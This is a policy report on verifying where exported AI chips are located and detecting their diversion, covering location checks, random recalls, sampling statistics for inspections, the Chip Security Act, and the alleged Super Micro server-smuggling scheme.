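Even a real video may show the wrong building. The camera can stamp its pictures with coordinates, but satellite signals often don't get through a data centre's walls, as Mulligan notes in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). A stamp made in the server hall is therefore not very reliable. It is safer to film without a break from the street to the rack, which takes a few more minutes but connects the serial numbers to an address.

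Neither form of video lets the auditor handle a chip or disconnect a cable herself. Video is therefore a reasonable way to follow up on an earlier inspection or respond quickly to a small anomaly, but a poor substitute for visiting a site she already suspects.

### Random return requests

Inspectors can also have chips sent to them. BIS would draw serial numbers at random from a registry and ask the holders to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check each chip's serial number and other identifiers against the record, then send it back.

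The deadline is short so that a holder who has sold the chip won't have time to retrieve it. Within a day or two, someone would have to find it in a Chinese data centre, remove it from a server, get it across a border and deliver it. But a courier can fly from southern China to Kuala Lumpur in an afternoon, so 48 hours might be enough for one chip if the buyer cooperates. Avellar and Grunewald want holders to use an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL, which would make it harder to ship the chip from somewhere else. BIS could also require the carrier to collect the chip from its recorded address within a few hours, and could request ten chips at once. Buyers who have paid smugglers' prices for chips are unlikely to lend them back repeatedly.

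Data centres regularly remove chips from servers when they fail, so removing a working one should cause little disruption. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them, or roughly five chips, per year. At the same rate, an operator with 2,000 chips would replace about nine a year. If BIS recalled one chip in 1,000 annually, that operator would have to remove two more.

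The figure comes from one centre. Others may replace more chips, which would make the extra requests even smaller by comparison. Unlike replacing a failed chip, recalling a working one costs the operator rental income, which the comparison leaves out. If a chip rents for $3 an hour and is away for a week, the operator loses about $500, or $4,000 if the job needs all eight chips in the server. BIS could avoid most of this loss by lending replacements from a reserve stock, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest.

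The government's costs would be larger. Embassies would need secure storage, standard procedures and staff who can recognise a swapped label or a replica. An embassy with a test server could also attest the chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose starting with a few high-risk locations such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Where several processors share one board, the holder would have to send the whole board.

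A return request also works for chips that are still boxed and have no power. Avellar and Grunewald would send the requests to end users, but BIS could also send them to resellers to check warehouse stock.

### Location measured from the chip

The time a running chip takes to respond to a message can help show where it is. Satellite positioning is a poor alternative because its signals are weak indoors and people can fake them.

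A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an attestation challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, and this one had to go there and back, so

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 200,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km from the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay. The time the chip takes to sign its reply also increases the calculated maximum distance, so signing has to be quick.

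If the landmark is in Singapore, that one measurement rules out mainland China, whose nearest city, Sanya on Hainan island, is almost 2,000 km away. Ruling out China from a landmark in Bangkok would require a faster reply, because part of Yunnan province is less than 900 km from there. Using several landmarks narrows the area further, since the chip must be inside all their circles. For example, a chip that replies to Singapore in 10 milliseconds and to Bangkok in 12 is within 1,000 km of Singapore and 1,200 km of Bangkok, an overlap that covers much of the Malay Peninsula.

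A dishonest holder can easily slow the reply down, but this only enlarges the area where the chip could be. Mulligan points out that the area may then cover the whole globe, which is suspicious in itself. Speeding the reply up is harder but possible. Even without tampering, replies usually take longer than the formula's minimum, so a regulator might set a generous limit to avoid false alarms. A smuggler could then use a private high-speed line to make a distant chip answer as fast as a nearby one on an ordinary connection. A strict limit would prevent this but would flag more chips that are where they should be. Someone who took control of a landmark could falsify its measurements, and a stolen device key would defeat this check as it would any other attestation.

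The method is also accurate only to about 20 miles at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to check which country a chip is in, but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city, so an illegal sale to a nearby company would not cause a mismatch with the recorded location.

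Above all, location measurement, like any check that needs a signature from the chip, doesn't work when the chip is in a box or switched off. Even after installation, a missing response doesn't show whether a chip has been diverted. Critics whose objections appear in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* note that some data centres have no outside connection, for security reasons, and that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. A smuggled chip in China would also fail to respond if its new owner kept it off the internet.

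A registry makes a chip's failure to reply more informative. If the record shows that a data centre installed chip 3001 in April, and the chip has replied every week since, then a missed reply in June is reason to call the data centre. Without a record, nobody would know that a reply was due. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, IAPS, the think tank that first estimated the method's cost, also recommends combining it with a central registry.

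The cost is low. Chip companies would need a firmware update, for less than $1 million, and 100 to 500 landmarks, for $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is $25,000 a year per landmark, or $2.50 to $12.50 a year per chip if the network served a million chips. IAPS also gives a lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up and maintain a software-only version for several years, which presumably excludes most of the landmarks. None of these amounts includes the staff who would investigate alarms.

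### Nvidia's tracking software

Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary location check for the H100, and that Nvidia has confirmed it is working on checks that use communication delays to its own servers, starting with Blackwell chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which gives operators an inventory of their chips, was voluntary at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would become compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, often called neoclouds. Customers can use the software to prove the identity and location of their chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS uses the records in its audits.

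Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Voltgrid News notes that the announcement gives no start date, no list of chip models and no penalty for operators that refuse. The requirement also leaves out companies that buy chips for their own use. A shell company that intends to ship its chips to China will not install the software.

Still, operators may have a reason to accept the software. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, said his firm would adopt it if it helped customers get approval to buy chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). He worried that honest Malaysian customers, who had already passed background checks, now faced another layer of compliance. If BIS processed licences faster for operators whose chips report regularly, it would ease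 that complaint and get better records.

Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after shipment. These visits are useful, but BIS should not rely on them alone, because Nvidia earns money from the buyers it is checking.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of checking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. According to CSIS, the original version required location verification within 180 days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised version in March 2026.

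The revised text, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that firms export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must show reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone has diverted the chip. The department needs to choose only one of the permitted mechanisms, which include location measurement and "periodic on-site audits or inventories", so it could carry out the law with physical counts alone.

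Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists a further option, company attestations, which here are statements by the company rather than signatures from the chip. This would be the cheapest option but by far the weakest, because a company diverting chips would be willing to sign a false statement. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a holder might know when to expect them. Commerce could fix this by requiring short notice in its rules.

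In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. But Nvidia now requires its foreign cloud customers to run location software, which makes it hard for the company to argue that tracking is infeasible. Critics cited by CSIS warned that major design changes take two to three years. That is a fair objection to requiring new hardware, but a much weaker one to requiring a software update.

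In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the package for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law. As of 4 December it had not yet done so, and the final text was still to come.

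### Who would do the checking

BIS has to police every kind of controlled export, not just chips. It can't do much more checking with its current staff, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the larger budget requested for 2027 would be enough.

Inspections can't be routine because they would take too many people. Suppose a team of two inspectors needs roughly a week for each site, including travel and the report, and manages 45 sites a year. Visiting 500 data centres twice a year would take 23 teams, or 46 people, not counting visits to resellers or follow-up on mismatches. Automated checks need fewer people but generate more work for investigators. If a million chips are due to report each week and 0.1 per cent fail to report, investigators have 1,000 missing reports to explain every week.

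CSIS argues that requirements for chips can't replace investigators, and recommends more staff, better data analysis and attachés in the countries through which smugglers ship chips. This is a good reason not to pass the Chip Security Act without also strengthening BIS, but a weaker argument against the technology itself, because a small staff can use location checks to decide where to look first.

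Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit private auditors, much as certification firms already trace timber and other commodities through their supply chains. The auditors would compare documents, run video calls and inspect sites, then send the results to BIS, which would investigate the serious cases. No such accreditation exists yet. BIS would have to give auditors secure access to some of its confidential export filings so they know which chips to look for.

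A holder who picks and pays a private auditor will prefer a lenient one. To avoid this, BIS could charge holders a fee, assign the auditors itself and rotate them between sites. It could then repeat a small share of the audits with its own staff and withdraw accreditation from firms that missed obvious problems. Auditors would still have no power to enter a building against the owner's wishes, so holders would have to agree to audits as a condition of their export licence.

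### A schedule of checks

Avellar and Grunewald recommend three layers of checks: continuous location measurement, periodic confirmation by video, and site inspections for high-risk exports and anomalies. The schedule below extends this layered approach to the stages before installation, and its intervals are only a starting point.

| Stage | Check | Who does it | What calls for a closer look |
|---|---|---|---|
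| Sale and shipment | matching papers for a random sample | auditor | different parties, quantities or destinations |
| Suspicious shipment | hidden tracker | BIS and other investigators | the box leaves its route |
| Reseller's warehouse | label scans, plus random return requests | reseller and US embassy | an overdue confirmation, or a chip that arrives late |
| Installation | attestation and a first location measurement for every chip | operator | no reply within 30 days of delivery |
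| Normal operation | weekly location measurement, random return requests and a yearly video walkthrough | software, US embassy and auditor | silence, a slow reply or a missing chip |
| High-risk site or unexplained mismatch | inspection at short notice | BIS or auditor | any chip the holder can't produce |

Data centres without an outside connection can't take part in the weekly measurement. Their operators would need more frequent video calls or inspections instead.

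In a hypothetical case, a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has 1,000 chips in 125 servers. One week, 40 chips fail to respond to the landmark in Singapore, and the operator explains that it has switched off five servers. An auditor calls the same day and directs a technician with a camera to the five positions. Three of the servers are there, and their 24 chips respond when the technician turns them on. The other two positions are empty. The operator says that those servers are away for repair, but the registry has no record of their dispatch. BIS now has a reason to send inspectors, who ask about the 16 missing chips by serial number and check a sample of the other 984.

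## How many chips to check and what a mismatch proves

After finding 16 chips missing, inspectors who go to the Johor data centre must decide how many of the other 984 to check, which depends on how small a loss they want to be able to detect. If another 50 are missing, 56 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one missing chip. For the same chance, they need 254 checks if another 10 are missing and 935, nearly all the remaining chips, if only one is.

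### The sampling formula

These figures come from a standard approximation:

n ≈ (1 − β^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)

N is the number of chips on the record, d is the number missing and n is the number to check. β is the chance that the sample contains none of the missing chips, so the detection probability is 1 − β. For 95 per cent detection, β is 0.05.

To see why the formula works, consider how each missing chip could escape a random sample. The first one escapes with probability 1 − n/N. If it does, the second escapes with probability 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on down to 1 − n/(N − d + 1) for the last. Multiplying these d factors gives the exact value of β. The factors are nearly equal, so the approximation replaces all of them with the middle one:

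β ≈ (1 − n/(N − (d − 1)/2))^d

Solving this for n gives the formula. For a site with 10,000 chips on record, of which 500 are missing, 0.05^(1/500) is about 0.99403, so n ≈ 0.00597 × 9,750.5 ≈ 58.2, or 59 checks. If 100 are missing, n ≈ 0.02951 × 9,950.5 ≈ 293.7, or 294 checks. Vets use the same formula to decide how many animals in a herd to test for disease. The *Statisticna tabela* on the Slovenian government's website, gov.si, gives the same two numbers.

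| Missing chips | Checks among 10,000 (95% detection) | Checks among 10,000 (99% detection) | Checks among 1 million (95% detection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 59 | 90 | about 6,000 |
| 100 | 294 | 448 | about 29,500 |
| 10 | 2,588 | 3,689 | about 259,000 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 950,000 |

A simpler version works when N is large and only a small share of the chips is missing. Every check then has almost the same chance, d/N, of hitting a missing chip, so β ≈ (1 − d/N)^n and

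n ≈ ln β ÷ ln(1 − d/N) ≈ −ln β × N/d

For a 95 per cent chance of detection, −ln β is about 3, so inspectors can find the number of checks they need by dividing 3 by the share of chips missing. That gives 60 checks if 5 per cent are missing and 300 if 1 per cent are. For a 99 per cent chance, they would divide 4.6 by the share.

The size of the stock hardly affects how many chips inspectors need to check if they want to detect a fixed share of missing chips. Wendelberger, in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, calculated that 59 checks are enough to detect a 5 per cent defect rate in any stock from 15,000 to 10 million items. But if inspectors want to detect a fixed number of missing chips, the sample has to grow with the stock, as the last column of the table shows.

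A rule such as "check 2 per cent of the chips at every site" is a poor one because it is less likely to detect the same rate of loss at a small site. Suppose 1 per cent of the chips are missing at each of two sites. At a site with 10,000 chips, the rule requires 200 checks, which have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. At a site with 500 chips, it requires 10 checks, and the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

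### How large a loss to look for

When the IAEA had to settle this for nuclear material, its advisers identified four terms that needed numbers, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*: the quantity that matters, how soon inspectors should detect its loss, how likely they should be to detect it, and the acceptable probability of a false alarm. The agency now chooses its sample sizes based on the chance of finding at least one defective item when the defects add up to a significant quantity, as Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.

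Chips have no agreed significant quantity. It could be based on the number of chips a forbidden training run would need. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) gives the minimum as H/(aT), where H is the number of operations in the run, a is the number one chip can perform in a day and T is the length of the run in days. For instance, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 chips if each performed 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. If that many were missing from a million on record, checking 93 at random would probably find at least one missing chip.

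*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, and it used a deliberately high world stock of 2.5 billion chips. On those assumptions, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation. With 10 million chips on record, the same formula gives about 230 to 2,300.

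These thresholds are too lenient for a single site. A smuggler can buy 300 chips from each of 100 holders and assemble a large cluster, and export law forbids diverting even one controlled chip. A more sensible target for a site visit would be detecting a loss of 100 chips, worth about $3 million at $30,000 each. BIS could use the larger thresholds for checks that sample the whole registry.

Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, saves effort by checking at two levels. According to Wendelberger, staff confirm that every item outside one vault is present, then measure a random sample of the items that have no tamper-indicating seal. A data centre could have software list every chip each week, while inspectors physically examine and attest a sample.

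### What a clean sample leaves open

If inspectors check 59 of 10,000 chips and find them all, they have not shown that the other 9,941 are there. Turning the formula round gives the largest loss that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

d ≈ (1 − β^(1/n)) × (N − (n − 1)/2)

After 59 clean checks, up to about 494 chips could still be missing, at 95 per cent confidence. After 294, the limit is about 100. Similarly, the IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), the international standard for inspecting plant shipments, says that an inspector may reject a shipment over a single pest in the sample, but warns that a sample without pests does not prove that the shipment has none.

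Inspectors are more likely to find a loss if they visit repeatedly. If 100 chips stay missing and inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of overlooking the loss on each visit, the chance that they overlook it on two independent visits is 0.25 per cent. But an agency that visits 100 such sites once each should expect to miss the loss at about five of them.

The basic formula also assumes that inspectors always notice when a chip they check is missing. *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, from the US animal-health agency APHIS, includes a term for tests that sometimes fail. If inspectors mistake a replica for a real chip one time in five, they need 368 checks instead of 294 to detect 100 missing chips among 10,000. This correction works only if the mistakes happen at random. If the replicas always fool inspectors, no sample is large enough, and inspectors need a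 better check, such as attestation.

### When whole racks go missing

Someone who sells chips illegally will often sell complete servers or racks, because buyers want working machines. This doesn't affect the formula if inspectors draw individual serial numbers from the whole site, but it matters a great deal if they save time by opening a few racks and checking everything inside.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips in 250 racks of 40, and the operator has sold ten whole racks of chips and replaced them with dummies. An inspector who opens two random racks and examines all 80 chips has only an 8 per cent chance of finding a dummy. If she instead checks one random chip in each of 74 random racks, her chance is 97 per cent. If the 400 dummies were scattered evenly across the building, that second method would still give her a 95 per cent chance.

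Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, which Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives as

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

where b is the number of units checked in each group and ρ measures how alike the units in a group are, from 0 to 1. When racks are either wholly genuine or wholly fake, ρ is 1 and D is 40, so 80 checks in two racks are worth only two independent checks. Inspectors should therefore spread their checks over as many racks as they have time to open.

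Diversion can also empty a whole site. If a million chips were spread evenly over 500 data centres and one centre had sold all its 2,000 chips, inspectors who visited ten centres at random would have a 2 per cent chance of choosing the empty one. BIS would do better to request one chip from every centre, which would take 500 requests and be certain to include the empty one. If that centre had sold only half its chips, five requests per centre would give a 97 per cent chance of asking for at least one missing chip. This is stratified sampling, which means dividing the stock into groups and sampling every group. The IPPC standard recommends it where practical because it almost always improves detection.

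### Keeping the sample unpredictable

A holder who knows which 294 chips the inspectors will check can sell the other 9,706. Checking every fortieth position, or always starting with the rack nearest the door, makes the sample easy to predict. LibreTexts' *Sampling to Detect Disease* points out that the stated confidence level applies only if the selection is formally random.

If BIS draws the sample in private, it can keep the holder from predicting it, but the holder may suspect that the agency is singling it out. If a private auditor draws it, BIS may suspect collusion. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, designed a draw that neither side controls. They had secret AI test questions and similar private data in mind, but the method would suit serial numbers. It works in this order:

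1. Whoever keeps the list sends a hash of every entry to several independent servers, which fixes the list.
2. A public randomness beacon, run jointly by a network of computers, publishes a new random value every three seconds. Nobody can predict the value unless enough of the network's members collude.
3. The value published two rounds after the list was signed determines the sample, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

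A cheat could still register several versions of a list and show only the one with the most favourable sample. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if ten of 1,000 items are bad and each sample covers 10 per cent of the list, the chance of escaping detection rises from 35 per cent with one sample to 88 per cent with five. Their servers therefore accept only one list under each agreed name. BIS could avoid much of this problem by using the registry's list instead of the holder's.

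Once the beacon publishes its value, the holder can calculate the sample too, so BIS should run the draw when inspectors have already arrived, or when it sends out return requests with a short deadline.

The holder also must not be able to claim that a chip it can't produce was shipped the day before. Los Alamos staff lock the affected records during an inventory, much as one of the GAO sites did. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests a minimum holding period between receiving and shipping chips, so that inspectors always have enough to examine. A data centre with a 30-day minimum, for example, could not plausibly claim to have shipped a chip it received last week.

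BIS could divide its checks between a random sample, which shows how common losses are, and sites with warning signs. It should keep the two sets of results separate, because a high rate of missing chips at suspicious sites is weak evidence about the rate at ordinary ones.

### How many mismatches are diversions

Suppose a registry contains one million serial numbers and someone checks every one. Smugglers have diverted 0.2 per cent of the chips, and ordinary error, such as a late entry or a misread label, causes a mismatch for 0.5 per cent of the rest. Both rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured either for chips.

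All 2,000 diverted chips show up as mismatches, but so do 0.5 per cent of the other 998,000, or 4,990 chips. Diversions are therefore 2,000 of 6,990 mismatches, or about 29 per cent. Accusing a holder of diversion because of a mismatch alone would be wrong about 71 per cent of the time.

The general formula is

share of mismatches that are diversions = s × p ÷ (s × p + e × (1 − p))

where p is the share of chips diverted, s is the chance that the check reveals a diverted chip, and e is the rate of ordinary error. Vets use the same formula to work out how many animals that look sick really are, as in the European *Scientific Opinion on the assessment of the control measures* for foot-and-mouth disease.

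| Ordinary error | Diverted chips hidden from the check | Diversions found | Ordinary mismatches | Share that are diversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | 2,000 | 4,990 | 29% |
| 0.05% | none | 2,000 | 499 | 80% |
| 0.5% | nine in ten | 200 | 4,990 | 4% |
| 0.05% | nine in ten | 200 | 499 | 29% |

Cleaner records make each mismatch much stronger evidence of diversion. They also save work. If each mismatch takes one working day and an investigator works 220 days a year, the first case would occupy 32 investigators and the second about 11. But accurate records don't expose hidden chips. The share of mismatches that turn out to be diversions is the same in the first and last rows, so an agency that judged its system by that share would rate the two equally, even though 1,800 diverted chips remain undiscovered in the last row.

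Europe's medicines system, which checks the serial numbers on packs against manufacturers' data, offers some evidence that error rates can fall this far. Soon after it started in 2019, about 3 per cent of scans produced false alerts, according to *Track & Trace*. The causes included missing or incorrect uploads, badly configured scanners and out-of-date pharmacy software. By December 2025 the alert rate was 0.08 per cent, according to Queirós in *EMVO and EMVS Update*. Progress was uneven, and a 2024 document from the Council of the EU still described false alerts from some national systems as too frequent. Even at the lower rate, 14 billion transactions a year produce about 11 million alerts. These rates are per transaction, not per pack, so they are only a rough guide to chips.

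False alarms also affect site visits. With ordinary error at 0.5 per cent, a sample of 294 chips has a 77 per cent chance of containing at least one mismatch even if the operator is honest. The sampling formula assumes that ordinary errors never cause mismatches. APHIS makes the same assumption about disease tests and recommends follow-up tests to remove false positives, but warns that a stricter procedure will also miss more real cases. Similarly, a reviewer who accepts any plausible excuse for a mismatch could clear diverted chips along with those mismatched through ordinary error.

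### Sorting the mismatches

Software can resolve many ordinary errors before an investigator gets involved. A late entry usually leaves a chip missing at one site and unexpected at another, and a repair swap usually leaves one chip missing and another unexpected in the same server. A diverted chip is usually missing with no unexpected chip to match it. If software matched up 80 per cent of the 4,990 ordinary mismatches in the first example, 998 would remain, and diversions' share of the unresolved mismatches would rise from 29 to 67 per cent. The software should accept a match only if the chip passes attestation at its new location. Otherwise, a smuggler's partner could hide a diversion by typing the missing serial numbers into its own inventory.

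The remaining mismatches need evidence from people.

| Class | Usual sign | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Late entry | a shipment near the date of the check | a carrier's receipt from before the check, and attestation by the receiver |
| Repair swap | a new serial number in the old chip's slot | the repair ticket, and the old chip itself or the manufacturer's receipt for it |
| Misread label | a number one or two characters off | a second reading by another person, confirmed by the device key |
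| Unreported sale | the holder names a buyer | an invoice, proof of payment, and the chip at the buyer's site |
| Theft | signs of a break-in, or an insider with access | a police report and access logs from before the inspection |
| Diversion | a gap with no explanation, often several together | the chip in a forbidden place or use, or shipping and payment records that lead there |

An investigator should first preserve the evidence by photographing the slot, saving the software's output, and locking the chip's record so that the holder can't later add a sale to explain the mismatch. A colleague then rereads the label. If the first reading was correct, the investigator looks for recent shipments and repairs, because these checks take minutes. She asks the holder for an explanation only after that, and requests documents that already existed on the day of the check.

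Inspectors can compare an operator's repair claims with expected replacement rates. At the rate of 0.45 per cent a year that researchers observed at an American supercomputing centre, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. Some sites will replace more because of chance or hotter rooms, but an operator that attributes 300 missing chips to repairs should be able to produce 300 returned chips or receipts for them.

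An unreported sale is a diversion if it needed a licence that nobody had. If the buyer is a legitimate company that could have received the chips under an exemption, the seller broke only a reporting rule. Thieves may sell to smugglers, so the search for a stolen chip has to continue even after a police report explains how the holder lost it.

According to *Safety Features*, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, lets a company first investigate an alert about a data error in its product itself, but the company must notify the regulator if it suspects falsification. That is reasonable for a drug maker, which loses money to counterfeits. But a chip holder may have caused the mismatch itself, so BIS or an independent auditor should approve how the mismatch is classified. Avellar and Grunewald propose that each inspection report record discrepancies and any explanations, and that BIS consult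 the reports when licences come up for renewal.

Some mismatches won't fit any class and should stay open as "unexplained", because failing to find an innocent explanation doesn't prove diversion. A missing chip is good grounds for a search, and perhaps for delaying the next licence, but prosecutors still have to show who sent it where.

When a sample turns up several chips missing without explanation, inspectors should count the whole site. If 6 of 294 sampled chips are missing, the best estimate for a site of 10,000 is about 200 missing chips, but the true number could easily be from 75 to 440. A full count gives the exact number and, more usefully, the serial number of every missing chip.

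### Why writing off a chip destroys evidence

After an ordinary write-off, the next count is compared with the corrected figure. Suppose an operator with 10,000 chips sells 40 a month to a smuggler and writes them off as losses. The first monthly count comes to 9,960, and the operator corrects the books. The second comes to 9,920, again 40 short. After a year 480 chips are gone, though no count was short by more than about 0.4 per cent.

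The write-off also removes the serial numbers from later checks. If BIS draws return requests only from active chips, it will never ask for the 480 that were written off. The operator has reset d to zero in the sampling formula. If customs officers seize one of the chips two years later, the registry may show only that it was lost or scrapped. The officers would no longer know which two checks it disappeared between, so they couldn't work out which staff were on duty or which carriers called at the site during that time.

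Companies can still keep accurate accounts if their financial books are separate from the registry. The operator records the loss for its accountants and tax authorities. In the registry, the chip's status changes to "missing", and the entry keeps the last confirmed holder, the dates of the last successful and first failed checks, and every explanation the holder has given. BIS closes the case only when someone finds the chip or independently confirms that it no longer exists. Until then the chip counts towards the site's total losses, so the operator in the example would have 480 open cases at the end of the year.

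### Why small tolerances hide large clusters

Many warehouse operators ignore differences between recorded and counted stock below a set percentage. Suppose 500 data centres hold 10,000 chips each, and inspectors ignore any shortage of up to 0.5 per cent. Each centre could lose 50 chips without an investigation, and together they could lose 25,000. That is within the range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips that *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* treats as enough for a serious violation. Even a tolerance of 0.1 per cent would allow 5,000 chips, worth about $150 million, to disappear.

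A tolerance that applies to a company's total stock is a more realistic danger than a smuggler recruiting 500 operators, which would be hard. A cloud company with 200,000 chips could stay within a 0.5 per cent tolerance even if 125 eight-chip servers, or 1,000 chips, went missing from a single building.

BIS can't send an investigator after every missing chip at once, so it needs thresholds. These should determine how quickly someone responds, but every case should stay on file regardless of size. One missing chip might trigger an automatic query with 30 days to answer, ten missing from one site might prompt a call the same day, and a whole missing server might prompt an inspection.

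Software should also add up the open cases by holder, reseller, chip model and delivery date. Four missing chips at one data centre don't look alarming, but if 20 data centres are each missing four and the same reseller supplied all 80, BIS should investigate the reseller. Ordinary errors also come in groups. A clerk who forgets to scan a pallet of eight servers creates 64 mismatches, and finding the pallet and attesting its chips resolves them all.

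## High chip value and holders who want the count to pass

A shop owner wants an inventory count to reveal theft because she bears the loss. A holder who has sold chips to a smuggler already has the money, and the shortage hurts him only if someone else finds it. BIS wants to find it but neither owns the chips nor controls the building they are in. The server builder has mixed incentives, since its compliance staff want to catch diversion while its sales staff want the customer's next order.

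Because chips are so valuable, a dishonest holder can also afford to spend more on hiding a diversion. At $30,000 each, the chips in one eight-chip server are worth $240,000, as much as about 190 of the sound systems in the stockroom example. A holder who has diverted several thousand chips could easily afford a crew to disguise it, whereas nobody would hire one to disguise the theft of a single sound system. US prosecutors allege that a holder hired such a crew in the largest chip-smuggling case so far.

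### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro, an American server builder. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant.

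The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the court papers, to order servers as if for its own use. The servers, many assembled in the United States, went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China, while false documents listed Company-1 as the end user.

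Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have not said how much of that total reached China over the two years, but they allege that servers worth at least $510 million went there between late April and mid-May 2025. New export restrictions were due on 13 May. According to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, Liaw had texted a Company-1 executive, "Let us run fast before May 13!"

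Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, describes how they put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

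Prosecutors describe three checks on Company-1's stock. For an audit that began in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Super Micro's staff. Before a stricter audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled rented warehouses with non-working replicas of servers, which the Department of Justice says numbered in the thousands. According to Gerut, the compliance worker was off site during the audit, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw placed new orders within days.

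The last check was in December 2025, when a Commerce Department officer came to verify that the servers were still with Company-1. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly set out some of the same dummies and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the two brokers. When the officer arrived, Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered questions about the stock.

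### What the defendants have admitted

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story, lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. According to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), he pleaded under a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027.

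Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea makes it much harder to doubt that a conspiracy existed, but it doesn't establish what Liaw and Chang did. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, tells readers to treat every fact in the indictment as an allegation.

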